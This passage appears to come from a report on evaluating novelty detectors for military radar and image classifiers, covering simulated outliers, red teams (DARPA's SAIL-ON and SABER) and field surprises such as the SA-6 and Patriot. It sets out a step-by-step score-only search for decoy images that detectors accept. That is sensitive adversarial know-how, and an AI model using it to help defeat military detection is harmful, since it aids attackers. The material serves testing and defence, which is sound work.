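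Li and Zhang tested the method on photographs from existing datasets, using thresholds that accept 95% of known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, their detector missed 10.5% of outliers on average, compared with 42.4% for VOS. The advantage was smaller with CIFAR-100 (46.7% versus 58.6%) and almost disappeared with ImageNet-1K (44.6% versus 46.0%).

The fifth step is a problem for military use because it rejects positions inside the T-72 cluster. If a new tank's description falls there, the algorithm will never generate an outlier like it. The outliers are also points rather than images, so an analyst can't look at one and judge whether such a vehicle could exist.

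In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) generated whole images, mainly to test detectors. They trained a generator to produce images that look like known ones but make several classifiers disagree about the class. Four large networks trained on ImageNet had AUROCs of 85% to 91% on a standard outlier set and 77% to 85% on the generated images. The networks ranked in the same order on both.

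Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that developers might therefore be able to evaluate detectors without a separate outlier set, provided that standard benchmarks reflect real performance. The evidence from borrowed datasets casts doubt on that assumption. Their selection rule has the same weakness as Li and Zhang's fifth step. They discarded images on which the classifiers agreed too closely, so the test would exclude an image that every classifier labels a T-72, which is what a good decoy would produce.

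### Painting strange objects into street scenes

Developers can also describe outliers in words. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* uses ChatGPT to list 90 objects that would be unusual on a street. The researchers use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to add these objects to real street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a known object. They then train an object detector, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, with "novel" as an additional class.

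The generator doesn't always follow the request. In 1,307 cases it replaced a car with another car, which would have taught the detector that cars are novel. The researchers found these cases with a second network that locates objects named in text, and restored the original photographs. This raised average precision on cars, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, from 51.0% to 54.7%.

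They tested the result on photographs of objects that were not painted in. The table shows the share of novel objects missed by their detector and two others. One is a VOS detector, and the other learned only known objects, with everything it found counted as novel:

| Test photographs | Known objects only | VOS | Painted-in outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 75% | 97% | 15% |
| LostAndFound | 71% | 83% | 35% |
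| RoadAnomaly | 39% | 60% | 43% |

On RoadAnomaly, the detector trained only on known objects missed slightly fewer novel objects than the detector trained on painted-in outliers, but it made 6,772 false detections, compared with 1,222 for the other.

This is fairly good evidence that training on generated objects helps with real ones. Part of the improvement could have come from the 20 of 90 prompts that named objects in the test photographs, but removing those prompts lowered one detector's average precision by at most 1.5 percentage points.

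Street photographs are a favourable case because image generators are trained on enormous collections of photographs. A radar version would need a generator trained on radar images, which are much scarcer. The prompts would also cover only vehicles that someone had thought of.

### How simulated vehicles differ from measured ones

The simulation gap is the difference between simulated and measured data from the same sensor and target. Researchers often study it with SAMPLE, a dataset the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. According to *IRASNet* (2024), SAMPLE contains 1,345 pairs of radar images. Each pair has a measured and a simulated image of the same type of vehicle from the same angles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the simulated vehicles stand on a uniform rough surface, so the brightness and graininess of the ground differ noticeably from those in measured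 images.

SAMPLE probably makes the gap look smaller than it would be for an adversary's vehicle. Its developers matched the simulation to detailed information about the vehicles the radar had recorded. The images also cover only 70° of the full circle of viewing directions. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that the developers shifted the measured images to align each vehicle with its simulated counterpart. In the field, nobody could do this without already knowing which vehicle the image showed. Camus and colleagues report that classifiers trained on SAMPLE's simulated images had reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones, but that accuracy fell to 66% in slightly less favourable conditions.

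A US Navy and Air Force team used SAMPLE in 2025 to examine how a novelty detector responds to the gap between simulated and measured images (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*). They trained 50 copies of a network, each from a different random start, on 806 simulated images of ten vehicles. The networks correctly identified the vehicle in 11% to 26% of a set of measured images, compared with 10% for guessing. When the team added very heavy random noise to the training images, accuracy rose to between 73% and 92%. These higher figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used the same measured images to choose the amount of noise.

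They then chose four of the networks, added a distance-based detector and set its threshold to flag 1% of noisy simulated images:

| Test images | Share flagged | Vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, usual elevation (about 14° to 17°) | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, elevation of 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
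| Photographs of small objects, and pure noise | 100% | not applicable |

Every vehicle in the first four rows belongs to a known class. At the usual elevation, the detector flagged 16% to 32% of the measured vehicles, although its nominal false alarm rate was 1%.

The detector flagged even more of the clean simulated images, though the classifier labeled nearly all of them correctly. This is probably because the networks were trained on noisy images, which made clean ones unusual by comparison. Even a detector trained entirely on simulations can therefore flag a simulated image as novel.

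This experiment included no unfamiliar vehicles, so it provides no evidence about how many a detector would miss. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tested that with an enlarged version of SAMPLE. They trained networks on simulated images of ten known vehicles and three others, which served as training outliers. To some networks they also gave up to 250 measured images of these thirteen vehicles. All the test images were measured, both those of known vehicles and those of unfamiliar ones, so the detector could not raise its score by recognizing simulations. The table gives the AUROC:

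| Measured images in training | One network | 25 networks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| 250 | 91.2% | 95.2% |

These AUROCs can be converted to miss rates if the scores of known and unfamiliar vehicles follow bell curves of equal width. At a false alarm rate of 5%, one network trained only on simulations would then miss about 63% of the images of unfamiliar vehicles, and the 25 networks trained with measured images would miss about 24%.

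Averaging helped only when the networks had seen some measured images, perhaps because 25 networks trained on the same simulations make the same errors. Adding measured images helped more than averaging did, even though none of them showed the unfamiliar vehicles in the test. A force that plans to rely on simulation should therefore still collect some measured images of the vehicles it has access to.

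### Flagging the simulation instead of the vehicle

Most military classifiers will have been trained on at least some measured images. If a tester gives such a classifier simulated images of a new tank, its novelty detector may flag them because the ground is too smooth or the noise has the wrong texture. The tester will count these flags as successes, but images of a real new tank would not have those faults. The same effect may explain why, in the 2023 Air Force Research Laboratory experiment, training on ships improved detection of simulated vehicles far more than detection of real held-out vehicles.

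A tester can check for this by simulating known vehicles as well. The simulated known vehicles should pass, and the simulated unknown ones should be flagged. Here are invented results for two detectors, both trained on measured images:

| Test images | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured known vehicles | 5% | 5% |
| Simulated known vehicles | 85% | 8% |
| Simulated new vehicle | 90% | 60% |

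Detector A has a miss rate of 10%, compared with 40%, and would look much better without the middle row. But it also flags 85% of simulated known vehicles, so most of its success probably comes from detecting that the data is simulated, not that the vehicles are new.

To compare the detectors fairly, the tester can raise each detector's threshold until it flags only 5% of the simulated images of known vehicles. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, detector A will then flag about 8% of the simulated images of the new vehicle, and detector B about 51%. These percentages also estimate how often each detector would flag measured images of the new vehicle at its original threshold, but only if simulation raises the scores of known and new vehicles by the same amount.

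The tester can check that condition on vehicles that have both simulated and measured images. For example, a developer could train a classifier on seven of SAMPLE's ten vehicles and use the other three as unknowns. Comparing the corrected prediction with the detector's results on measured images of those three would show whether the correction worked well.

Even a successful control can mislead if the models of known vehicles are better than the model of the new one. Engineers can measure a T-72 in a museum but may have only photographs of the new tank. A fairer control would use a T-72 model made only from photographs by people without access to the vehicle. Camus and colleagues came close to this when they trained classifiers on simulated images. They downloaded one 3D model for each MSTAR vehicle from the internet, assigned generic materials and made no adjustments to match the measured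 vehicles. Their best classifiers correctly identified the vehicle in 87% of measured images. This is encouraging for recognition, but it doesn't establish whether a novelty detector would classify such simulations as familiar.

A miss in a simulated test is often more informative than a flag. If a detector accepts a simulated new tank despite the artificial ground and noise, there is good reason to worry that it would also miss a real one.

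### Drones defined by their rotors

In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) simulate drones without a 3D model, using numbers such as blade length and rotor speed. Spinning blades shift the frequency of a reflected radio signal in a repeating pattern. The repetition rate is the number of blades per rotor times the rotations per second. Two-bladed rotors turning 200 times a second on a racing drone produce 400 repetitions a second, while two-bladed rotors turning 55 times a second on a heavy six-rotor drone produce 110.

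Kulhandjian and Aslanyan trained a generator to produce signal images that match chosen rotor values, and added these images to a classifier's training data. They modelled five types of drone and a bird, and held out one, two or three of the drones as unknowns. They refer to "real samples", but the experiments they describe use simulated signals for every type and no flight measurements. Because the known and unknown drones were all simulated, the detector could not identify the unknowns by recognising them as simulations. However, the results don't show how it would perform on a real drone.

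The headline result is for sorting unknown drones into types. With two unknown types, the grouping scored 0.965, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained without generated images scored 0.970. Detection was much weaker, with an AUROC of 55.7% for telling unknown drones from known types, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, the AUROC was 24.5% with one unknown type, 48.9% with two and 56.4% with three.

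For a novelty detector, the AUROC matters more than the grouping score, because the system can group only the drones it has already flagged. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan consider the grouping score more important. The AUROCs seem unstable. Both experiments held out the same pair of drones, but the new generator did better than an ordinary one in the first and worse in the second.

How unknown these drones were is also debatable. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan describe first training the network on about 100,000 generated signals that cover a wide range of rotor values, and both drones in that pair fall within the range. The network had no label for a racing drone, but it could have learned from signals much like a racing drone's.

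### Changing one factor at a time

Defenders of simulation can accept that its absolute scores are unreliable and still argue that it allows controlled comparisons that recordings do not. In an afternoon, a simulator can generate data for the same tank at the same angle on nine kinds of ground with nothing else changed, which is impossible with real recordings.

Camus and colleagues carried out such a study, although for classification and not for novelty detection. They produced sets of 21,600 images that differed only in how the radar waves bounced between vehicle and ground. They trained classifiers on each set and tested them on measured MSTAR images:

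| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating | 82.3% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4% |
| Extremely rough | 85.9% |
| Random mixture of nine rough grounds | 86.5% |

This shows that a rough surface matters a great deal and that a mixture works as well as the best single choice. The mixture is especially useful when nobody knows where the fighting will be.

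A tester could map a novelty detector's failures in the same way. They might lengthen the hull of a simulated T-72 by 10 centimetres at a time and record when the detector begins to flag it. All the images would share roughly the same simulation faults, so a change in the flag rate would probably come from the longer hull. If the detector accepts everything up to an extra metre, the force knows which variants to look for in its archives or build as mock-ups. An automated search can look for the worst variants directly, but a map also shows how quickly detection improves as the variants become less like the worst ones.

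The map still needs to be checked against measurements. Camus and colleagues also took the classifiers trained on mixed ground and tested them on simulated images, which they had altered to make them harder to classify. Average accuracy was 93.6%, about seven percentage points higher than on measured images, so the simulated test alone would have underestimated the error rate by about half.

### Scenarios that have never occurred

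Many factors change at once in a crisis. A single scene may contain dozens of vehicles, some unfamiliar, while jamming interferes with a radar that is already damaged. A detector that works with one new vehicle may fail in such a scene. The street-scene detector was trained on images with at most three painted-in outliers each. It missed 43% of novel objects on RoadAnomaly, which includes dense groups such as flocks of sheep. Crowding may have contributed to the misses, but so may the source of the photographs, which come from the web rather than from cameras on vehicles.

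Testers can create some difficult conditions by altering real recordings. *IRASNet*, for example, changed the brightness of measured vehicles relative to the ground around them. This approach keeps the real vehicle and sensor, so it requires fewer guesses than a full simulation. However, it cannot show how the radar would have behaved if a jammer had overloaded its receiver, because the signal is recorded after it passes through the receiver.

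The number of combinations is large but not always prohibitive. Ten factors with five settings each give nearly 9.8 million combinations. At Salsa's speed of about 0.02 seconds per image, generating one image of each would take a little over two days. Salsa doesn't model jamming, and a realistic scene would take longer. Even so, knowing which settings are realistic and how they affect one another is probably a harder problem than computing time.

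Testing each factor alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, which jamming alone raises to 5% and rain alone to 4%. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve and the two effects on them add up, jamming and rain together raise the rate to about 14%. But if jamming overloads the receiver, the combined rate could be very different, and neither single-factor test would have revealed this.

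Testers cannot compare a simulated scenario with an event that has not happened, but they can validate its parts, for instance by measuring a jammer's effect on the radar at a test range. They can then combine two or three parts in an exercise, but they should record the simulator's prediction first. Otherwise, engineers can adjust the simulation until it matches the result, and such a match is weak evidence that it will predict the next exercise. Successful predictions justify more trust in the simulator under similar conditions, and officials who accredit a simulation for a particular use would need such evidence. The adversary's choices remain a guess, because no exercise can establish how an opponent will combine decoys, jamming and new equipment.

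Testers can at least find out how much each guess matters. If a detector misses about half of the simulated new tanks at every plausible jamming strength, they can conclude that the detector has a problem without knowing the true strength. If the miss rate ranges from 5% to 60% depending on the strength, they should report the whole range, because an average would depend on how likely they thought each setting was.

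## Anomalies built by red teams and by automated search

Unlike the testers in the methods described so far, red teams and search programs deliberately look for outliers that defeat the detector under test. Their results give an estimate of the worst case, limited by their time, tools and access, but are a poor guide to the average miss rate.

An opponent with a copy of the detector can also search for decoys it misses, and the chance of finding one rises quickly with the number of tries. If the detector misses 2% of decoy designs, ten random designs have an 18% chance of including at least one that works, and 100 have an 87% chance. A detector can therefore do very well in an ordinary test and badly against a red team without either result being wrong.

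### Searching for the outliers a detector accepts most readily

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, automated the search. Their method needs only the novelty score that a detector returns for each image:

1. Choose a set of ordinary outliers, such as the SVHN house numbers, and a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a variation on them.
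2. Generate one image and record its novelty score.
3. Change the numbers slightly at random, generate the new image and score it.
4. If the new image looks more familiar to the detector, move to it. If it looks less familiar, move to it anyway with a probability that shrinks as the score gets worse.
5. After 2,000 such steps, keep the most familiar-looking image of all those visited.

The fourth step lets the search leave dead ends by sometimes accepting a worse score. The search accepts 37% of steps that worsen the score by one standard deviation of the known images' scores, and 14% of steps that worsen it by two. A simpler search, which adjusted one number at a time, got stuck.

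Yoon and colleagues used three generators. The first shifts, rotates, resizes or slants an existing outlier, and the second changes its colours. The third is a neural network, trained on the outlier set, that turns a list of 64 numbers into an image of a new house number.

They ran the search against 14 detectors with CIFAR-10 as the known data. Three were already known to fail on house numbers, and the search reproduced their known weakness for blurry, nearly uniform images. The other 11 had AUROCs above 93% on ordinary house numbers. The table covers the best seven. Its last column, which follows from the ranks that Yoon and colleagues report, is the false alarm rate a tester would have to accept in order to flag even the most deceptive newly drawn image:

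| Detector | Ordinary house numbers | Shifted or rotated | Recoloured | Newly drawn | False alarm rate to catch the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI (combines several scores) | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% | 31% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 82% |
| ROWL (adds background classes) | 99.7% | 67.5% | 96.9% | 65.9% | 97% |
| ATOM (trains on hard outliers) | 99.6% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 85% |
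| SNGP (a distance-aware network) | 99.4% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% | almost 100% |
| SSD (distance, trained without labels) | 98.9% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 47.9% | 93% |

These seven detectors are within one percentage point of each other on the ordinary test, but they differ by up to 72 points on the newly drawn images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, each accepts at least one image that the search found.

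The new ranking does not carry over to other outliers either. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the search with photographs of faces, CSI's AUROC on newly drawn images was only 48.4%, and ATOM had the best score at 77.1%. Training against one kind of attack also gave limited protection against another. Three other detectors, trained to withstand noise or tiny pixel changes, scored 94% to 99% on ordinary house numbers but only 57% to 75% after shifts and rotations. CSI held up well against shifts and new colours, probably because its training had used similar changes.

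The worst images often had something in common. For example, the Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images, and SSD repeatedly accepted photographs of blond white women. A developer can act on such patterns, but an average miss rate would have hidden them.

Images that deceived one detector tended to deceive others of a similar design. Outlier exposure and CSI, which work quite differently, each caught the images that most deceived the other. Running two dissimilar detectors together might therefore help, but Yoon and colleagues did not search for images that deceive both, as an informed opponent would.

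These detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so their results are out of date, but a tester could run the same search on any detector that returns a score. The result would still depend on how thorough the search was. The full search requires 10 million scores. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues report for one graphics card, that takes about half an hour for outlier exposure and three days for CSI, excluding the time to generate the images. A tester who allowed one day for each detector would search CSI much less thoroughly and might mistake a slow detector for a robust one.

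The search is also limited to what its generator can produce. A generator trained on house numbers produces only house numbers, so the search could not have found a deceptive photograph of a bridge. For radar, someone would have to supply a generator of vehicle images and then check that the most deceptive image did not simply show a T-72, which the detector should accept. The search also succeeds with a single deceptive image, whereas a physical decoy has to look right from whatever angle the radar views it.

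### Outliers selected against one network

Outliers from a successful search are an unreliable test for every later detector, as ImageNet-O shows. Dan Hendrycks and other researchers published this set in 2021 because the usual outliers were too easy. They chose photographs of objects outside the known classes that ResNet-50, a widely used network, had trouble recognising as novel when its highest class confidence served as the novelty score.

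Galil and colleagues also tested their 525 networks on ImageNet-O, and ResNet-50 did worst. They call the set "strongly biased". Selecting the images against ResNet-50 guaranteed it a poor score, whether or not it is a poor detector in general. The other networks scored well partly because nobody had selected images against them.

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of all possible decoy designs, and their misses are independent. A red team develops designs against the first detector and keeps 50 that get past it. The first detector misses all 50 and the second misses about 20% of them, so the first appears to miss five times as many decoys, even though both have the same miss rate over all possible designs.

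A red-team set becomes a less reliable measure of performance once the detector it was built against is replaced. If the second detector replaced the first, the miss rate on the old set would fall from 100% to 20%, which the force could mistake for a great improvement. If the developers also trained the replacement on the 50 designs, the miss rate on that set could fall to zero while fresh designs still got through as often as before. The old set remains useful for checking that an old fault has not come back.

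Galil and colleagues addressed this problem by keeping the procedure and rebuilding the outliers for each network and scoring method. A red team can likewise attack each new version of a detector with the same time, budget and access. This is fairer than reusing the anomalies it built against an earlier version, though the team will have learned something between attempts.

### Novelties kept from the developers

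People can try things that nobody thought to put into a generator. Paul Scharre, who writes on military uses of AI, describes a test in which US Marines got past a person detector by simple improvisation. The story is second-hand and includes no miss rate, so it deserves much less weight than a documented trial. If it is accurate, the Marines found, with little effort, a gap that the developers' own tests had missed.

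The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, complained in its solicitation *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) that researchers usually tested their methods on novelties of their own making. DARPA built the SAIL-ON programme around separating the two jobs, with one group writing software that generated novelties, preferably in ways that nobody could predict, and another building AI systems to handle them. A government team was to check the results independently and run a final test on a military problem.

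The programme ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) look back on it in *Introduction to open-world AI*, which is partly an insider's account because one of them, Ted Senator, was DARPA's contact for the solicitation. Ten teams designed systems and six evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. Most of the test worlds were games, such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, but there were also image and activity recognition tasks and a separate task relevant to the military.

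SAIL-ON's evaluators sorted novelties into eight types. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess. The radar examples in the last column are invented:

| Type of novelty | Chess example | Possible equivalent for a radar |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A vehicle of an unknown type |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | A drone that plans its own route |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Launchers that move off seconds after firing |
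| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | Tanks parked among civilian lorries |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the captor a piece | Two jammers that take turns |
| Environment | All pieces move forward every three turns | Flooded ground |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | Vehicles sent out to draw fire |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | Wrecks that reappear after repair |

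Developers of military novelty detectors mostly test for the kind of novelty in the first row, and sometimes the sixth. A detector that scores one image chip at a time could not detect several of the others, because each chip would show a familiar tank on familiar ground. To detect those, it would have to follow a scene over time.

Each trial began with a series of normal cases. At a point unknown to the system, the evaluators introduced a novelty, which then stayed. They recorded how many cases passed before the alarm, and they counted a trial as correctly detected only if the system raised the alarm after the novelty appeared and not before. This rule is strict because a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% per case would spoil 63% of trials that began with 100 normal cases, so it would have to gather evidence over several cases before raising an alarm. A good score on such trials is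 hard to compare with a miss rate for single chips.

Holder and colleagues report lessons from three major evaluations, whose scores are published elsewhere. They found that coping with a novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, which is the most awkward lesson for anyone who relies on novelty detectors. Some systems kept performing well because their methods didn't rely on whatever had changed. Identifying the type of novelty did not help systems adapt significantly better either. This is only partly reassuring for a military classifier, because even a robust one cannot correctly name a vehicle that is not on its list.

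Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to measure a novelty's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the system that faces it. Galil and colleagues found the same with photographs. Keeping the novelties secret made the results difficult for outside reviewers to verify, but Holder and colleagues still consider the secrecy essential.

SAIL-ON's evaluators were independent, but they mostly worked to produce varied novelties rather than to defeat a particular system. Their tests therefore measure how a system handles novelties kept secret from its developers more than how it withstands an attack.

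### DARPA's red team for vehicles and drones

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) calls for proposals for a newer programme, which would build a red team and toolkit for attacking the AI in military systems under realistic conditions. The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments that last a week each. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small rotor-driven drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance.

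The attackers start without passwords, planted software or the internal settings of the networks they attack. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will also compare several levels of access, from white-box, where the attackers can inspect the system's workings, down to "hidden-box". The comparison shows how much secrecy protects the system. Guarding the network may be enough to stop an attack that works only with white-box access, but if an attack works with hardly any access, the force has to change the system.

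DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the attacked system's performance as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are weights. DARPA expects effectiveness to rise by 10%, 20% and 40% over the first experiment in each exercise.

The formula measures the attackers, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of the system. With equal weights of one-third, a first experiment with P = 0.60, T = 0.50 and C = 0.40 gives an effectiveness of 2.0. If the team then cuts T to 0.25 and C to 0.22, effectiveness rises to 2.8 and meets the 40% target, but the vehicle still has 60% of its performance, so anyone validating a system would want P reported separately.

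P also does not measure the novelty detector's performance alone. A vehicle might slow down because its detector missed a disguised obstacle, or because the detector correctly flagged a harmless oddity that the red team left in the road. Both count as successful attacks. The second is a real danger for any system that stops or calls an analyst at every flag, since an opponent who cannot hide from the detector may overload it instead.

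Contractors joined SABER in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a listing on the contract-tracking site BidPulsar, shows $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin the same month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. If the planned 24 months began in February, the ground-vehicle exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

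No results seem to be public as of October 2026, and detailed results may never be released, because the exercises require security clearances and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of battlefield AI in operation as "largely unknown".

### What a success or a failure proves

If a red team gets a decoy past a detector, the detector has a weakness, however well it scores on benchmarks. How much the weakness matters depends on how the team did it. A deceptive image file shows only that the detector fails to flag that file. Someone would still have to build an object that makes a real radar record such an image in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and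 had access to the system's workings. A success on a test range by a team without inside knowledge is much stronger evidence of danger.

Failure to break the detector is harder to interpret. It limits what that team could do with its time, access and imagination, and an adversary may have more of each. The effect of time alone is easy to calculate. Suppose the red team and the adversary both try designs drawn at random from the same pool, and consider the worst outcome for the force, in which the red team finds nothing and the adversary then finds a gap. The chance of this depends on the share of designs that the detector misses, but it has a maximum:

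| Adversary's tries, compared with the red team's | Highest chance that the red team finds nothing and the adversary succeeds |
|---|---|
| The same number | 25% |
| 10 times as many | 72% |
| 100 times as many | 95% |

With 100 tries for the red team and 1,000 for the adversary, the 72% occurs when the detector misses about 0.24% of designs. The red team then has a 79% chance of finding nothing, and the adversary has a 91% chance of finding something. Real adversaries would do better, because they learn from each try instead of drawing at random. A report that a red team failed is therefore hard to use unless it states how many designs the team tried and what access it had.

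A red team from the detector's own side may have white-box access, which an adversary would have to steal, so a detector that survives white-box attacks has passed a harder test in that respect than it may ever face. But the team probably reads the same research as the developers, buys from the same suppliers and shares their idea of what a battlefield looks like. Its time is also limited. SABER's experiments last about a week each, while an adversary's engineers could spend years on one radar.

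Independence from the developers removes the temptation to test what one already knows how to handle, but not the habits that both groups share. Intelligence about the adversary can help counter those habits by identifying materials, jammers and tactics for the red team to imitate. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, lists the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command among the programme's partners, and they may be able to supply such information. But a team that imitates only what intelligence has reported will miss whatever the adversary has hidden, which is the problem novelty detectors are supposed to address. It seems sensible to let part of the team work from intelligence and the rest ignore it.

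Each SABER exercise has four experiments. The red team uses only existing tools in the first and brings new ones to the other three. If a system stays the same between rounds of testing and the red team still finds new weaknesses in later rounds, the system probably has more. If the developers make repairs between rounds, the next round tests the repairs, and the count of new weaknesses no longer measures how many the original system had.

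Two teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. If the first team finds ten weaknesses and the second finds eight, four of which the first team also found, then the second team has found 40% of the first team's weaknesses. If it has also found 40% of all weaknesses, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Teams with similar training will tend to find the same weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. SABER's contractors share everything they build within a single red team, which probably makes their attacks stronger but rules out this comparison.

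## Surprises recorded in the field

Red teams and simulators produce only novelties that someone on the tester's side thought of. In field cases the novelty was real and came from an adversary, a manufacturer's mistakes or the weather. But few of these cases involve a novelty detector in the modern sense. Most concern radar warning receivers, radar filters or classifiers without a detector, so they cannot be used to estimate the miss rate of a detector that scores radar chips. They are still good evidence of what testers had left out, which part of a system failed to catch it, and how people eventually noticed.

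### The SA-6 in 1973

A radar warning receiver detects signals from the radars that guide missiles and alerts the pilot, who can then jam them. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Israel had developed countermeasures over the years for two Soviet missiles that Egypt and Syria operated, the SA-2 and SA-3. In 1972 and 1973, the two countries also acquired 25 battalions of a newer mobile missile, the SA-6, for which Israel had no countermeasures.

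Werrell, in *Archie to SAM*, writes that observers had seen the SA-6 in 1967 but never in action. Its radars changed frequency rapidly and used frequencies outside the range Israeli equipment covered. Doyle, in *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF*, writes that US officers offered Israel a jammer setting meant to distract the missile's radar seeker. The Israelis declined because they feared the missile would follow the jamming signal to the aircraft. After the war, Israel's chief of staff told visiting US congressmen that he had "no good answer now to the SA-6".

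The evidence about the warning receivers is weaker. SimHQ, an enthusiasts' website, reports that the main problem was detecting a launch, and that hurried modifications gave pilots a reliable warning tone by the third day of the war. That may be right, but the site is weak support for a technical claim about secret equipment. According to Doyle, Israel also had only 30 receivers for about 230 Skyhawk attack aircraft, so roughly seven in eight had no receiver that could have missed the signal. Spotters in helicopters warned pilots of launches instead.

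Israel discovered the gap through its aircraft losses. On the Egyptian front, it lost 32 aircraft in the first 1,897 sorties, a rate of 1.69%, which fell to 0.29% for the rest of the war. The modified receivers may have helped, but the CIA gives another reason for the fall, which is that on 10 October the air force stopped attacking the bridges over the Suez Canal, where Egypt had concentrated its air defences. Equipment, tactics and targets all changed within days of each other, so the loss rates do not show how much damage the unfamiliar signal did. The CIA also doubts that electronic warfare made a major difference to the outcome.

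The Israeli navy did much better against the Styx, a missile it had faced before. Egypt had sunk one of its destroyers in 1967, hitting it with three of the four Styx missiles fired. By 1973, each Israeli missile boat had a receiver that could detect the Styx search radar, and rockets that scattered chaff to draw the missile away. Egypt and Syria fired about 50 missiles without a hit. The receivers were only part of the reason, since the boats were fast and the Arab crews fired from maximum range. But the navy had spent six years preparing for the Styx, while the air force had never faced the SA-6.

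### Scuds that broke up in flight

Preparation helps less if the stand-in behaves differently from the real weapon, as the US Army found with its Patriot missile. Werrell reports that Patriot hit 17 targets in 17 tests between 1986 and January 1991. In those years it also showed promise against ballistic missiles by intercepting two stand-ins, a US Lance missile and another Patriot.

The missiles Patriot faced in the 1991 Gulf War were Soviet Scuds that Iraq had modified to fly farther. They were 40% to 50% faster than the originals and so poorly made that they tended to break up near the end of their flight. The remains corkscrewed down among debris that acted as unintended decoys. Even if the two stand-ins had been a random sample of ballistic missiles, two successes would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that Patriot would fail against no more than 78% of missile types.

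It is still unclear how badly Patriot failed. The US commander at first claimed complete success. By April 1992, the Army put the success rate at 70% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. US government auditors found that the Army was highly confident of a destroyed warhead in only 25% of engagements, and had its strongest evidence for a third of those. An outside critic concluded that Patriot had almost totally failed. Patriot is an interceptor, so these figures also include errors in steering and detonation. But the dispute still illustrates a general weakness of field evidence, which is that investigators may have only wreckage to work from and lack the correct answers that a tester has for every image.

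In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot also misclassified a familiar object, a British Tornado jet, as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists several causes from the British inquiry, including Patriot's rules for classifying targets and the lack of an identification signal from the Tornado. A novelty detector might have flagged the missing signal, but it could not have corrected the rules for firing.

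### Slow objects that radars filtered out

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, traditionally watched for fast bombers and missiles. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever is not relevant to the threats they expect. Velocity gates discard echoes from slow objects, and other filters remove objects by altitude and, according to FlightGlobal, by size.

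In early 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon about 200 feet tall drifted across North America before a US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD had not detected four earlier balloons when they approached or crossed the United States, according to Andrew Erickson's notes on a 6 February briefing, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command and United States* (2023).

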